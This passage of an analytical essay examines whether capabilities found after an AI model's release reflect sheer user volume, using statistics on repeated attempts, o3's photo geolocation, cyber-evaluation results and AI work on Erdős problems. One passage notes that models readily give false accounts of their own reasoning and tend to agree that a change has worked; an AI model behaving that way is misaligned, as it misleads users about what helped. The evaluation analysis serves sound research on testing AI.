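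The error is large in real tests. Astra's average success rate on the 29 game tasks was 50.6%. At that rate, the formula predicts that Astra would solve 88% of the tasks within three attempts, or between 25 and 26 of them, but it solved 18. Qwen3.8-27B had an average rate of 51.7% and 20 attempts at each task. The formula puts its chance of missing any given task at about one in two million, but it missed about 54 of the 507.

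This mistake can make evaluators look worse than they were. Suppose evaluators attempt each task in the Beta(0.5, 9.5) example 100 times and report an average success rate of 5%. A critic who applied the simple formula would expect them to have solved 99.4% of the tasks and would blame incompetence for the 29% they left unsolved. The mistake also exaggerates what the public can achieve, since someone could multiply a low average rate by a huge number of users and conclude that those users will soon solve everything.

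*CurveShift* (Meng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared models released before and after September 2024 on competitive programming problems. It also examined whether the older models would catch up on the hard problems if their ten attempts counted as one long try. These models solved 3.8% of the hard problems per attempt. A simulation that treated attempts as independent predicted that they would solve 19.6% within ten attempts, but they solved 7.0%, less than double the single-attempt rate.

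Meng and colleagues replaced the simulation because it could not reproduce the actual results. The new one allowed attempts by the same model at the same problem to be correlated. They measured a correlation of about 0.51 on the hard problems and concluded that the failures were systematic and not just bad luck. The newer models solved 27.6% of the hard problems in a single attempt, which an older model did not match in ten.

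A simple explanation for the correlation is that a given model can solve some problems and not others. Two attempts at the same problem then tend to have the same result because they share the same success rate, even if neither affects the other. Bay and Yearick found direct evidence for this in a small Llama model, which answered 500 mathematics problems 256 times each in five separate sessions. The correlation between attempts was about 0.40, and nearly all of it came from differences in difficulty between problems. The correlation that remained within any one problem was about 0.0007. Bay and Yearick tested only one model with one set of settings, and CurveShift covers only ten attempts by models that are now old, so neither study's figures should be applied to a new test without checking.

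### The effective number of samples

Statisticians who survey households have long had a similar problem. People who live together tend to resemble each other, so ten people from one household are less informative about the country than ten from different households. Bay and Yearick apply the standard correction to AI tests, treating each task as a household and each attempt as a member. The effective number of samples is

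n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ),

where *n* is the number of attempts at a task and ρ (rho) is the correlation between attempts at the same task. If ρ is 0, all *n* attempts count in full. If ρ is 1, every task always succeeds or always fails and a second attempt is worthless. For anything in between, the effective number rises with *n* but never exceeds 1/ρ.

The limit can be very low. Bay and Yearick calculated ρ for the Llama 3 results that Brown and colleagues had published, and got values between 0.41 and 0.61. At those values, ten thousand attempts at one problem give about as much information about the model's average accuracy as one attempt at each of two different problems. A better estimate requires more problems, because repeating the same ones measures accuracy on those problems very exactly but adds hardly any information about the others that could have been in the test.

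The volume of public attempts could still explain much of what is found after release, even if millions of attempts are worth only a handful of effective samples. The effective number of samples governs estimates of average accuracy, not coverage. The thousandth attempt at a task adds little to an estimate of the average, but if it is the first to work, it matters a great deal to someone who needs only one success.

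In the Beta(0.5, 9.5) example, ρ is 1/11, so 100 attempts at a task have an effective number of 10, and 10,000 attempts have an effective number of just under 11. The extra 9,900 attempts are nearly useless for measuring average accuracy, but they raise coverage from 71% to 97%. Putting the effective number into the simple formula would give coverage of about 40% and 43%, which understates both values and misses nearly all of the improvement.

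An evaluation team that wants an accurate average has good reason to try each task only a few times and use its remaining attempts on new tasks. The average it reports may be very accurate, but the team will still miss many of the things that the model can do only occasionally. To find those, it needs to make many more attempts at the tasks that matter most.

### Tasks that more attempts never solve

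Repeated attempts don't help with a task whose success rate is zero. If a fraction π₀ of the tasks have zero success rates, more attempts can bring coverage close to 1 − π₀ but not above it. The Beta distributions above assume that every task has a positive success rate, so they overestimate coverage after very many attempts if some of the real tasks are impossible for the model.

Brown and colleagues tried eight Pythia models on the competitive programming problems, and none of them solved a single problem in 10,000 attempts, perhaps because their training had included less code. Gemma-2B solved 7.1% of the same problems, so one model's repeated failure at a task doesn't show that the task is impossible for other models.

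With 10,000 attempts at each problem, Llama-3-70B-Instruct found the listed answer to all but one of the school-level word problems. The researchers then discovered that the listed answer to that problem was wrong, so the failure had nothing to do with the model's ability.

It is hard to establish that a model's success rate on a task is exactly zero. Brown and colleagues note that a model that gives every possible sequence of words some probability will, in principle, solve everything if it has unlimited attempts. Some rates are so low that they might as well be zero, but higher rates can still be mistaken for zero. If the true rate is 1 in 10,000, there is a 37% chance that 10,000 attempts all fail, yet a million attempts would produce about 100 successes. Astra's three failures in a row on each of 11 game tasks are even weaker evidence of a zero rate, since a model with a 20% success rate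 on a task would fail it three times in a row about half the time.

The trend over several attempts can hint at how much more attempts would add. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*, from October 2025, examined 16 runs of OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent on a set of difficult mathematics problems. Each doubling of the number of runs raised the share of problems solved at least once, but by about one percentage point less than the previous doubling. A simple extrapolation suggested that further doublings might add another 6 points in total, which would have left many problems unsolved however often anyone ran the model.

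ChatGPT Agent also solved 14 problems that no other model in the comparison had solved. Epoch AI thinks this is probably because it was the only model with a web search tool, which would have helped on problems that call for adapting obscure results. If so, the model used the tool to solve problems that it might never have solved without it, even with more attempts. When users succeed with a tool like that and evaluators could have used it too, the number of attempts doesn't explain the users' success.

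## What counts as an attempt when millions of people use a model

How many attempts users have made with a model depends on what they were searching for. Users mostly want different things, and those who want the same thing ask for it in different ways. Their messages therefore can't all be counted as attempts in a single best-of-N search, in which somebody makes N attempts at a task and keeps the best.

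### Three kinds of search

Strictly, best-of-N means repeating one method on one task, which evaluators do routinely. The *OpenAI o3 and o4-mini System Card* (OpenAI, 2025) describes testing o3, a reasoning model released that April, on more than 100 hacking challenges. OpenAI ran the model 16 times on each challenge to estimate how many it could solve within 12 attempts. It solved 89% of the challenges at high-school level, 68% at college level and 59% at professional level. Each attempt at a challenge started with the same instructions and tools, so the attempts differed only by chance.

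People can also keep the task and change the method. OpenAI had o3 attack a simulated online shop 30 times knowing little more than the goal, and another 30 times with a rough plan of attack. It never succeeded. When OpenAI gave it part of the code for a solution, it succeeded fairly reliably. Thirty failures don't rule out a low success rate, but changing what the model had to work with achieved something that 30 retries had not. (Part of a solution is a much bigger hint than a new prompt, so this was not a test of what o3 could do unaided.)

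The remaining option is to change the task. If a model already does something well but nobody has asked it to, the first person who asks will probably succeed without luck or a special prompt. The size of this search is the number of different tasks people ask for, so a million students who want help with the same essay explore no more than one student does.

A user who discovers a capability has chosen a task, worded a prompt and received one of many answers the model might have given. The number of attempts explains the discovery only if the hard part was getting that answer, rather than choosing the task or wording the prompt. If the evaluators lacked the method or the task, they could have repeated their test many times without finding the capability.

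### Rare methods and rare luck

Suppose a model can do a task, but only with certain methods. Let *q* be the chance that an attempt uses one of these methods, and *r* the chance that such an attempt succeeds. If people choose their methods independently, each attempt succeeds with probability *qr*, and the first success takes 1/(*qr*) attempts on average.

Exchanging the values of *q* and *r* leaves that average alone but changes nearly everything that happens afterwards:

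| | Rare method | Rare luck |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that an attempt uses a working method (*q*) | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 2 |
| Success rate with a working method (*r*) | 1 in 2 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Average number of attempts to the first success | 200,000 | 200,000 |
| Chance that 500 independent attempts all fail | 99.75% | 99.75% |
| Average attempts per success, once people know the method | 2 | 100,000 |
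| Expected successes if a million people then try it once each | 500,000 | 10 |

Before the first success, the results can't distinguish these two situations. Afterward, a user who has found a rare method can post the prompt online, and anyone who uses it will succeed half the time. If the user was just lucky, copying the prompt only doubles other people's success rate, from 1 in 200,000 to 1 in 100,000, and most who try it will decide that the report was wrong. A replay test, which measures *r*, can show which happened.

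The success rate *r* depends on the model and the method, but *q*, the chance that an attempt uses the working method, depends on who is searching. Expert evaluators might try that method once in 100 attempts, compared with once in 100,000 for the public. If *r* is one half, the experts would succeed in 0.5% of their attempts and have only an 8% chance of seeing no successes in 500. But evaluators can also search worse than the public. If they run all 500 attempts with one standard prompt and one set of tools, they test a single method, and the 499 repeats barely help them find a different one. The simple calculation assumes that evaluators and users draw their methods from the same pool, which is false in both cases.

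The distinction also determines which attempts to count. An average success rate over all the methods people use applies to every attempt at the task, while the rate for the one method that worked applies only to attempts using that method. Someone who measured a success rate of one half for the rare method and multiplied it by all 200,000 attempts at the task would expect 100,000 successes, when there had been about one.

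### Locating photos with o3

In the game GeoGuessr, players guess where a Google Street View picture was taken. In late April 2025 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported that o3 was startlingly good at this. The model correctly identified a nondescript beach in a photo as Marina State Beach in Monterey, California.

Piper used a very long prompt. It told o3 to list what it could see before interpreting anything, to name exactly five candidate regions, and to argue against its own first choice. Piper had built up the prompt by asking o3 after each mistake how it could have avoided the mistake, then adding its answer.

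Astral Codex Ten's *Testing AI's GeoGuessr Genius* reported Piper's view that the prompt significantly improved the results, and tested the prompt on a Street View picture and several private photos. From a picture of a flag among some rocks, o3 correctly identified the location as near Gorak Shep in Nepal. It also correctly placed a featureless plain in the Llano Estacado, on the border of Texas and New Mexico, though its exact guess was about 110 miles off. It failed on a dorm room and a patch of lawn. Romero (2025), in *OpenAI o3’s GeoGuessr Skills Reveal Something Deeply Unsettling About AI*, wrote that o3 didn't play nearly as well without the right prompt, but suspected that a simpler one might work.

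On this account, the ability depended on a rare method that somebody had finally found. A year later, in *The famous o3 "GeoGuessr" prompt did not work*, Goedecke tested this by running o3 twice on each of 200 photos, nearly all of them outdoor scenes, once with a plain prompt and once with Piper's.

| | Plain prompt | Piper's prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Guesses within 25 km | 58 | 59 |
| Guesses within 100 km | 109 | 99 |
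| Guesses within 500 km | 176 | 172 |
| Median error | 83 km | 102 km |

The difference of ten photos at 100 km could easily be chance. If the two runs are treated as separate samples, the 95% confidence interval for the effect of Piper's prompt runs from about 15 percentage points worse to 5 points better. So the test doesn't show that the long prompt did harm, but it makes a large benefit unlikely. However, Piper's prompt requires the model to stop and get the user's permission before it searches the web, so an automated test may not have used the prompt as Piper did. The photos were public, and some may have been in o3's training data, but that would have helped it with either prompt.

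Smaller tests from the time fit Goedecke's result. In Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Comments On AI Geoguessr*, a reader ran the long prompt on ten photos. Four guesses were within about 3 km, two of them after a follow-up question, and the other six were between 230 km and 10,500 km off. The reader noticed that o3 did best at tourist destinations. Willison (2025), in *Watching o3 guess a photo’s location is surreal, dystopian and wildly entertaining*, used only the prompt "Guess where this photo was taken". For a photo of an ordinary street in El Granada, California, o3's first guess was about 200 miles away and its second was right. o3 turned out to have some information about Willison's location, but it also gave convincing answers for photos from Madagascar and Buenos Aires.

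An evaluator who had tried ten photos like Goedecke's with the plain prompt would have had a 99.96% chance of at least one guess within 100 km, and a 97% chance of one within 25 km. So the number of public attempts can't explain the difference between users and evaluators, and a better prompt probably doesn't either. The users had been searching for a question to ask, and once they asked it, the answers were easy to get.

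Users were asking o3 to work out where photos were taken by April 17, the day after its release. Hawkins (2025), in *ChatGPT can now guess where a photo was taken*, described them giving it restaurant menus, neighbourhood streets and selfies from outside bars, and it often named the exact venue. PC Gamer's *There's no need to overshare on social media* (2025) includes a post from the same day by a user whose friend had supplied a random photo of a library, which o3 identified in 20 seconds. Goedecke writes that o3 had been out for two weeks before anyone noticed how good it was at this, but these users had found the ability before Piper's beach photo made it famous.

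### What OpenAI already knew

OpenAI had tested an earlier model, the first version of GPT-4 that accepted images, for this ability. The *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023) lists geolocation among its privacy tests and reports that, on public datasets, the model could generally identify a city at best, which made it less useful for finding a person. The card also reports that a fifth of the prompts in a sample from early users were general requests to explain or describe an image, including questions such as "where is this?" So in 2023 OpenAI knew about the risk and knew that users were asking such questions.

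The o3 card reports no geolocation test. Its image tests cover refusals to identify people, unjustified guesses about them (such as which person in a picture is more dangerous), and sexual and self-harm content. Outside testers also looked for unsafe answers to questions about images. OpenAI's *Thinking with images* (2025), published the day o3 was released, gives scores for academic questions, charts, basic perception and finding details in pictures, but none for geolocation.

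Yet OpenAI evidently knew that o3 could locate at least some photos. BGR's *ChatGPT Just Got Mind-Blowing Computer Vision Powers Like In The Movies* describes a launch demonstration in which OpenAI gave o3 a view through a window and asked which films had used the location. To answer, o3 first had to work out where the view was. When journalists asked about privacy, OpenAI replied with a statement that listed "identifying locations in emergency response" among the model's uses, according to PC Gamer.

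Locating photos may not have been a post-release discovery by the strict definition, since people at OpenAI had seen o3 do it. There seems to have been no measurement, or at least no published one, of how well it did this on ordinary photos. The untested-task explanation comes closest to fitting, but the task was hardly obscure, since OpenAI had tested for it before and its own demonstration depended on it.

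The ability wasn't new with o3 either. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet had already impressed Willison on similar photos. Astral Codex Ten mentions two public benchmarks for AI geolocation. One ranked a Google Gemini model above o3, and the other ranked o1, OpenAI's previous reasoning model, first. *Evaluation of Geolocation Capabilities of Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) cites several studies of how well AI models locate street views, as well as a test in which o3 located 50 private selfies much more accurately than non-experts did.

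Katrina Mulligan, OpenAI's national security lead, called the level of detail in o3's answers a major jump from o1. She showed o3 placing a street-level picture in the right district of Bulgaria, according to Via Satellite's *OpenAI Demos Geospatial Capabilities of New Reasoning Models* (2025). She also said OpenAI was still "in the very, very early stages of figuring out what these models can do".

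Results from one model don't carry over to the next. With the plain prompt, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 placed 74 and 77 of Goedecke's 200 photos within 100 km, compared with 109 for o3. An evaluator who assumed newer models would be at least as good would have been wrong, as would one who relied on the city-level results from 2023.

### Why total traffic is the wrong count

When a model usually succeeds at a task in one attempt, it hardly matters whether it receives a thousand messages or a billion. The number of attempts matters for harder tasks, but there are far fewer attempts at those tasks than total messages.

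ChatGPT users sent over 2.5 billion messages a day in mid-2025, according to UNU's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*. Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, in *How People Use ChatGPT*, found that practical guidance, seeking information and writing accounted for nearly 80% of conversations. Programming made up 4.2% of messages by UNU's account, or about 105 million a day, but hardly any of those will be about exploiting a particular kind of bug in a particular kind of program.

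The relevant share also differs between products. In its *Economic Index report* on February 2026 usage, Anthropic (2026) classified 35% of conversations on Claude.ai, its consumer site, as computer and mathematical tasks. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) covers only ChatGPT accounts that individuals manage. It excludes company accounts and the coding product Codex, so OpenAI warns that it probably understates technical use. Figures for ordinary chat could badly mislead someone estimating how often the public has tried to do something difficult with code.

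Counting messages doesn't give the number of attempts either, because an attempt runs from a fresh start to a final answer and can take a lot of work. In one attempt, o3 spent nearly seven minutes on Willison's photo of El Granada and cropped it about 25 times. Anthropic notes that its coding agent, Claude Code, splits a job into many smaller API calls, which Anthropic labels as distinct tasks in its analysis, so counting calls could turn one long attempt into hundreds.

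The useful figure is the ratio of users' attempts at a task to evaluators' attempts at the same task. If both groups have the same success rate per attempt, then whatever that rate is, users must make at least about 58 times as many attempts for there to be at least a 95% chance that evaluators see no success and at least a 95% chance that users see one. (The exact ratio for small success rates is ln 20 divided by ln(20/19).)

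Suppose users send 5 billion messages a day and one message in 10 million is an attempt at the task. That makes 500 attempts a day, or 15,000 in the first month. If the evaluators made 500 attempts, users made 30 times as many, although their total traffic that month was 300 million times the size of the test. The volume explanation is weaker at 30 to 1 but still plausible. At the success rate most favourable to it, about 1 in 4,400, there is an 86% chance that the evaluators would miss the ability and the users would find it. If the task was so expensive that the evaluators made only ten attempts, the ratio rises to 1,500 to 1, which makes the volume explanation more plausible.

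The figure of one in 10 million is invented, and outsiders are unlikely to be able to measure the real one. A developer can do better by sampling its own traffic. OpenAI did this for the GPT-4V system card, looking at how early users asked about people's identities, medical problems and CAPTCHAs (puzzles websites use to keep out bots).

Total traffic is a better guide to how many different tasks people try, though still a rough one. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that six months after signing up, users send 50% more messages a day and have tried twice as many kinds of task. The count of task types is a running total, so it cannot fall. It also relies on 53 categories, which are probably too broad to separate working out where a photo was taken from describing it.

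In Anthropic's sample, the ten most common tasks made up 19% of Claude.ai conversations, down from 24% three months earlier, so use had become less concentrated. But almost all the tasks had already appeared in earlier samples, so new users were mostly adding attempts at familiar kinds of work. A use as specific as working out where a photo was taken could still have been new without appearing as a new category.

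### Copying and learning

Even a correct count of relevant attempts can mislead, because users influence one another. Whether copying matters depends on what was hard to find. If people try *J* different methods *n* times each, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − q[1 − (1 − r)^n])^J.

Take 200,000 attempts in total, with the two sets of values from the earlier table:

| How people make the 200,000 attempts | Rare method | Rare luck |
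|---|---|---|
| Everyone chooses a method independently each time | 63% | 63% |
| 20,000 methods, ten attempts with each | 18% | 63% |
| 200 methods, 1,000 attempts with each | 0.2% | 63% |

Copying other people's prompts is a very poor way to search when few methods work. A reliable method succeeds within a few tries, and trying a bad one a thousand times is no more useful than trying it once. If half the methods work but any one attempt rarely succeeds, it makes practically no difference whether people share them. Jensen's inequality applies again here, with methods that vary in quality instead of tasks that vary in difficulty. Sharing prompts also makes attempts correlated, which lowers the effective number of samples.

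Once somebody has found a working prompt, copying has the opposite effect. In the rare-method example, a million people who copy the prompt produce half a million successes. These are good evidence that the method is reliable, but they all come from one discovery and don't show how many attempts that discovery took. An estimate of the size of the search should therefore include only attempts made before the prompt became public.

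An attempt is more likely to succeed if the user has learned from earlier failures. Suppose there are 1,024 possible prompts, of which exactly one works, and it works every time. Someone who picks at random and forgets every failure needs 1,024 attempts on average. Someone who never repeats a failed prompt needs about 512. If each failure also rules out half of the remaining prompts, the search takes at most about ten attempts. A skilled user who can tell why a prompt failed may therefore need about a hundredth as many attempts as someone who guesses at random.

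But learning from failures only helps if the lessons are true. Piper learned in this patient way, and as far as Goedecke's test can show, the resulting prompt was no better than a single plain sentence. Goedecke's explanation is that o3 was already good at the task, so it kept doing well with the long prompt, and the prompt got the credit. Asking the model for advice didn't help, because models readily give false accounts of their own reasoning and tend to agree that a change has worked. A user misled in this way may even do worse than someone trying prompts at random, since each new prompt is a small variation on the last.

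Some evidence suggests that people improve at ordinary use. Anthropic found that users who had signed up at least six months earlier were about 5 percentage points more likely than newer users to have a successful conversation. The difference was about 3 points when Anthropic compared conversations about the same narrow task, and about 4 when it also controlled for the model, the type of use and the country. Anthropic acknowledges that part of the difference may be selection, because people who got poor results may have left. Another limitation is that Claude itself judged which conversations had succeeded. An average over everyday tasks, most of which go well anyway, also can't show how much faster an expert would find a method for something that nearly always fails.

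Evaluators also learn from failures, sometimes with better information than users have. In the attack on the simulated shop, OpenAI recorded which stages each run reached as well as whether it succeeded. With the rough plan, the models tended to get stuck when trying to run their own code on the shop's web server. An evaluator who knows that can work on that step next, whereas a user who sees only that the attack failed may start again with a different prompt. Thirty attempts by a team with this information could explore the useful methods more thoroughly than thousands by users who don't share their results.

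## Which successes are recognized and reported

The third premise of the argument is that someone recognizes a success and reports it. Suppose a model gives one user in a million a correct proof of an open conjecture and gives everyone else wrong proofs. If that user can't tell that the proof is correct, nobody will hear about it.

### Producing an answer and picking it out

Coverage counts a task as solved if any attempt succeeded, even if no one can tell which one. Bay and Yearick contrast it with selection, choosing one answer without knowing which attempts were right. Coverage keeps rising with more attempts, but selection soon stops improving.

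Suppose a model answers a question correctly in 10% of attempts, gives one particular wrong answer in 30%, and gives many different wrong answers in the rest. A hundred attempts will almost certainly include the correct answer. But someone who picks the most common answer will nearly always be wrong, and ten thousand attempts would make that mistake even more certain. Brown and colleagues found that selecting answers by majority vote or with reward models, which are trained to score answers, didn't improve much beyond several hundred attempts.

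Users can't pool their answers and choose the most common one, because each user typically sees only one or a few answers and doesn't know what the same question produced for other people.

A good verifier removes the difficulty of recognizing a success. Programmers can run a test suite, and a proof assistant such as Lean can check a proof written as code. Bay and Yearick point out that most domains have no sound verifier, and that wrong answers can pass many of the checks people use instead.

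Checking ordinary written proofs can take a lot of expert work. The First Proof project tests AI systems on problems that mathematicians have solved but not yet published. According to The Sociable, systems including GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Deep Think confidently produced proofs for all ten problems in the team's own early tests, but only two held up under expert review. In the second round, four AI systems submitted 39 solutions. *FrontierMath Erdős* reports that the organizers needed thirty expert referees, with two or three checking each solution, to establish that seven of the ten problems had at least one passing answer.

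A checker's mistakes matter more when successes are rare. Suppose a checker accepts every correct answer and 2% of the wrong ones. If half of a model's answers are correct, 98% of the accepted answers are correct. If one answer in 1,000 is correct, the figure drops to about 5%. At one in 100,000, an expert would have to read about 2,000 accepted answers to find a correct one.

Under the volume explanation, evaluators missed a capability because its success rate is low. The lower the rate, the less likely anyone is to notice a success, unless successes are easy to check and the check is almost never wrong. The explanation is therefore most plausible for outputs such as working exploits and formal proofs, and much less plausible for abilities that only a panel of experts could confirm.

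Evaluators have the same trouble, so they favour questions with known answers. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems that a computer can grade. With a score that high, the test can measure almost nothing more, and anything else the model can do in mathematics is harder to grade.

### What silence after release can show

Someone who runs an exploit knows at once whether it worked, and people who upload their own holiday photos can immediately check a model's guess about where they were taken. But a new laboratory procedure may take weeks to try, and nobody can score a forecast about 2030 until then.

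Suppose users make a million attempts at something with a success rate of 1 in 10,000, so the model succeeds about 100 times. If each success has an even chance of becoming public, at least one almost certainly will. If the chance is only 1 in 1,000, there is a 90% probability that none will. A model that lacked the ability would certainly produce no public reports of success, so the likelihood ratio is then about 1.1, and the absence of reports is almost no evidence that the model lacks the ability.

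Some users also have reasons not to report their successes. A criminal with a working exploit won't post the prompt, although the victim may eventually notice the attack.

If nobody reports a capability in the year after a model's release, that is fair evidence that the model lacks it, provided many people would want the capability, could easily check the results and would boast about them. A lack of reports is very weak evidence of whether the model could help an expert design a pathogen, and a developer shouldn't cite it in support of evaluators who found no such ability.

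### How hobbyists found proofs

Open mathematical problems are a good case study because some solutions take minutes to check and others take months, and because a few researchers have published their failures. Many come from Paul Erdős, who posed thousands. The mathematician Thomas Bloom collects his problems at erdosproblems.com, which listed 1,217 in September 2026, 652 of them unsolved.

Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (August 2026) describes how two hobbyists, Kevin Barreto and Liam Price, began giving batches of Erdős problems to AI models in December 2025. GPT-5.2 made little headway when they told it a problem was unsolved, so they learned to present problems as easier than they were. Price then had a fresh instance of the chatbot check each solution, and repeated the process until he had something that looked workable.

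On Christmas morning Barreto posted a proof for problem 333 and announced it as the first Erdős problem that an AI had solved entirely by itself and before any human. A few hours later another user pointed out that Erdős had settled the question in a 1977 paper. On January 4, 2026, Barreto and a collaborator used GPT-5.2 Pro to solve problem 728, and this time nobody could find an earlier proof. Barreto used another AI tool, Aristotle, to certify the logic.

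Price says he doesn't know enough mathematics to verify the solutions himself. Barreto helped him find mathematicians who were willing to, and many people in the website's comment section knew the literature. Few other subjects have a forum like that. Even there, Bloom complains that people post AI-written papers of 100 to 200 pages that no human has read or ever will. If one of them contains a correct proof of something important, it may go unnoticed.

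Human mathematicians overlook successes too. A remark in a 1981 paper answers Erdős problem 1089, though its authors seem not to have realized it.

Bloom was surprised that, until OpenAI's first major result in May 2026, most of the new solutions came from hobbyists and undergraduates using public models rather than from companies with stronger internal models. This is some of the best evidence that the public can find what professionals miss. However, it doesn't show how much of their success came from more attempts and how much from better methods. By Barreto's account, misleading the model about a problem's difficulty was a better method, but without a record of failed attempts, nobody can tell how much trying more often added.

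### Failures that nobody announces

The mathematician Terence Tao discussed unreported failures in a lecture at the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians. *FrontierMath Erdős* summarizes his four objections to the usual evidence about AI and open problems. The first is reporting bias: "Successes are announced and failures are not." Nobody can calculate a success rate without a list of the problems people tried. Tao's other objections are that people often leave out the number of attempts and the cost, that the extent of human help is unclear, and that part of a solution may already have been in the literature.

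He had given a similar warning in January. The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem* reports his complaint that successes go viral while negative results rarely get published. It also describes a new database of AI attempts at Erdős problems, compiled by Paata Ivanisvili and Mehmet Mars Seven. The success rate was 1–2%, and the successes were mostly on the easier problems.

At that rate, someone who tries 100 problems should expect one or two solutions. A post that reports only those solutions makes the model look far more reliable than it is. Because the successes cluster, 1–2% is an average, and the chance of solving a particular problem can be higher or lower.

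*Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026), published by Google DeepMind, gives a fuller count. From December 2 to 9, 2025, the team ran an agent called Aletheia on all 700 Erdős problems then listed as open on Bloom's website. The agent checked its own answers in ordinary language, and mathematicians graded the ones it accepted.

| Stage | Number | Share of the 700 |
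|---|---|---|
| Problems tried | 700 | 100% |
| Answers that passed the agent's own check | 212 | 30% |
| Answers that people could definitely mark right or wrong | 200 | 29% |
| Technically correct | 63 | 9% |
| Correct and addressing the intended question | 13 | 1.9% |
| Apparently new | 4 | 0.6% |

The agent's own check was unreliable. Of the 200 answers that it had accepted and people had clearly graded, 137 were fundamentally flawed. Another 50 were valid proofs of something Erdős hadn't meant to ask, often because the agent had misunderstood a definition. Human graders also disagreed about the original solution to problem 1051. Four of five mathematicians accepted it, while the fifth thought one step lacked rigour, and they still disagreed after debating it.

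Checking whether correct answers were new took longer than anything else. The count of new solutions fell from as many as nine to four as the team and outside experts found older proofs. Feng and colleagues judge that none of the four would merit a research paper by itself. They also list the solution to problem 281, the one in The Decoder's headline, as redundant, although the AI's proof differed from the older one.

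Nobody graded the 488 answers that the agent had rejected, because the team didn't have enough experts. If any of those were correct, Aletheia produced more than 13 good answers. The 1.9% is therefore how often the system and its graders together found correct answers, and the model could have produced them more often.

Formal checking avoids flawed proofs. In May 2026 another DeepMind team reported running an agent on all 353 statements of Erdős problems that had by then been translated into Lean. The agent resolved nine, or 2.5%, and Quanta Magazine gives the cost as a few hundred dollars per problem. But Lean can check only that a proof establishes the statement as translated. According to *FrontierMath Erdős*, the nine statements came from seven problems, and the agent unambiguously resolved four of them. Whether it resolved a fifth depends on what Erdős meant by "density", and the other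 two remain open because the agent settled only some parts or a variant.

### A test with a fixed list and budget

Epoch AI built its benchmark of open Erdős problems so that successes could be compared with a known number of attempts. *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (Epoch AI, September 1, 2026) explains that nobody knew how many people had tried such problems with AI, which ones they had tried, or how much computing they had used. Nobody will ever have a complete count, because anyone with a chatbot can try. The most impressive results had come from AI companies, which could have reported this information for their own work but had disclosed little.

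Bloom chose the 68 conjectures he thought most interesting and difficult from those open in August 2026. Because he fixed the list in advance, the results include failures as well as successes. Each model gets one attempt per conjecture, without help, and can use up to $300 of computing and 72 hours. It must prove or disprove the conjecture in Lean, so a success can be recognized without a referee working through the proof. A model can't have memorized a complete solution if its training data end before anyone published one.

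In the September results, a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68, the 3% mentioned earlier. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. Astra also disproved a third conjecture during the run, but Epoch AI didn't count it because the $405 cost was slightly over budget. Counting it would have raised the score to 4%.

Leaving out failed attempts makes a solution look cheaper than it was. Astra's two successful attempts cost $218 and $247, or about $230 per solution. The whole run, including the failures, cost roughly $20,000, or about $10,000 per solution.

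Epoch AI also made further attempts with Astra, using bigger budgets and various set-ups. Including these, Astra solved five of the conjectures at least once, for a total of more than $220,000:

| Conjecture | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

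Luck mattered for problems 548 and 571, but Astra solved problems 74 and 126 every time, so for those two the hard part was having a strong enough model and giving it the problem.

Epoch AI attempted each of 56 other conjectures two to five times, and all 172 attempts failed. If the average success rate over those attempts had been 2%, the probability of 172 failures would have been at most about 3%. Nobody could have calculated this limit on the average rate from announcements of successes. The rate for any one conjecture could still be higher.

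Even this test can miss a success, because a model may find a correct argument and then fail to write it in Lean, particularly if the argument relies on results that nobody has formalized. OpenAI's disproof of Erdős's unit distance conjecture in May 2026 was 18 pages long in ordinary language, while the later Lean version had 1.2 million lines. *FrontierMath Erdős* warns that its scores may substantially underestimate mathematical ability for this reason.

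### The Jacobian counterexample

On July 19, 2026, Levent Alpöge announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which he said he had found with Claude Fable 5. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* identifies him as a mathematician at Anthropic and Harvard, so he was not a typical user.

The conjecture is about polynomial maps from *n* complex numbers to *n* complex numbers. A map's Jacobian determinant, calculated from its partial derivatives, is nonzero wherever the map can be reversed locally. Tao (2026), in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, states the conjecture that if this determinant is a nonzero constant, the whole map has a polynomial inverse.

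A counterexample of this kind is about as easy to check as a major result can be. Alpöge's was an explicit map in three variables. A reader can calculate the determinant, confirm that it is a nonzero constant, and then find two different inputs with the same output, which proves that the map has no inverse. Mathematicians call this a generator–verifier gap, meaning that the object is hard to find but easy to check.

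Fortune (2026) reports that others had verified the result in less than a day, by the time the mathematician Kevin Buzzard woke up in London the next morning, and that Alpöge's post soon had more than 20 million views. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) presents an independent computer check dated July 21.

So premise 3 holds here as well as it ever could, but nobody seems to have published how often Alpöge or anyone else ran Fable 5 on the conjecture, which prompts they used, or how many other conjectures they tried without success. Ramos and colleagues note that the announcement credits Akhil Mathew with prompting the question, so people contributed at least the choice of task. Fable 5 was able to help find the counterexample, but its success rate could have been one in two or one in 10,000.

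Six weeks later, Epoch AI reported that Fable 5 had settled none of its 68 conjectures. An evaluator who saw only that result would have had no sign that the model could contribute to famous open problems, even though it had already done so. The two findings are compatible, because a model with a 1% chance on each conjecture would settle none of the 68 about half the time, and because Epoch AI used different conjectures and required the model to settle them in Lean without help. But we can't tell from these findings whether Alpöge had a better method, a more suitable problem or more attempts.

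A replay test, in which Fable 5 tries the conjecture again many times without web access, could still help. *FrontierMath Erdős* reports that, as of October 29, 2026, no model Epoch AI had evaluated had a published knowledge cutoff later than June, so Fable 5 shouldn't have seen the counterexample in training. The test would measure how often a given prompt works, but not how many prompts Alpöge had tried.

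### What OpenAI disclosed in October

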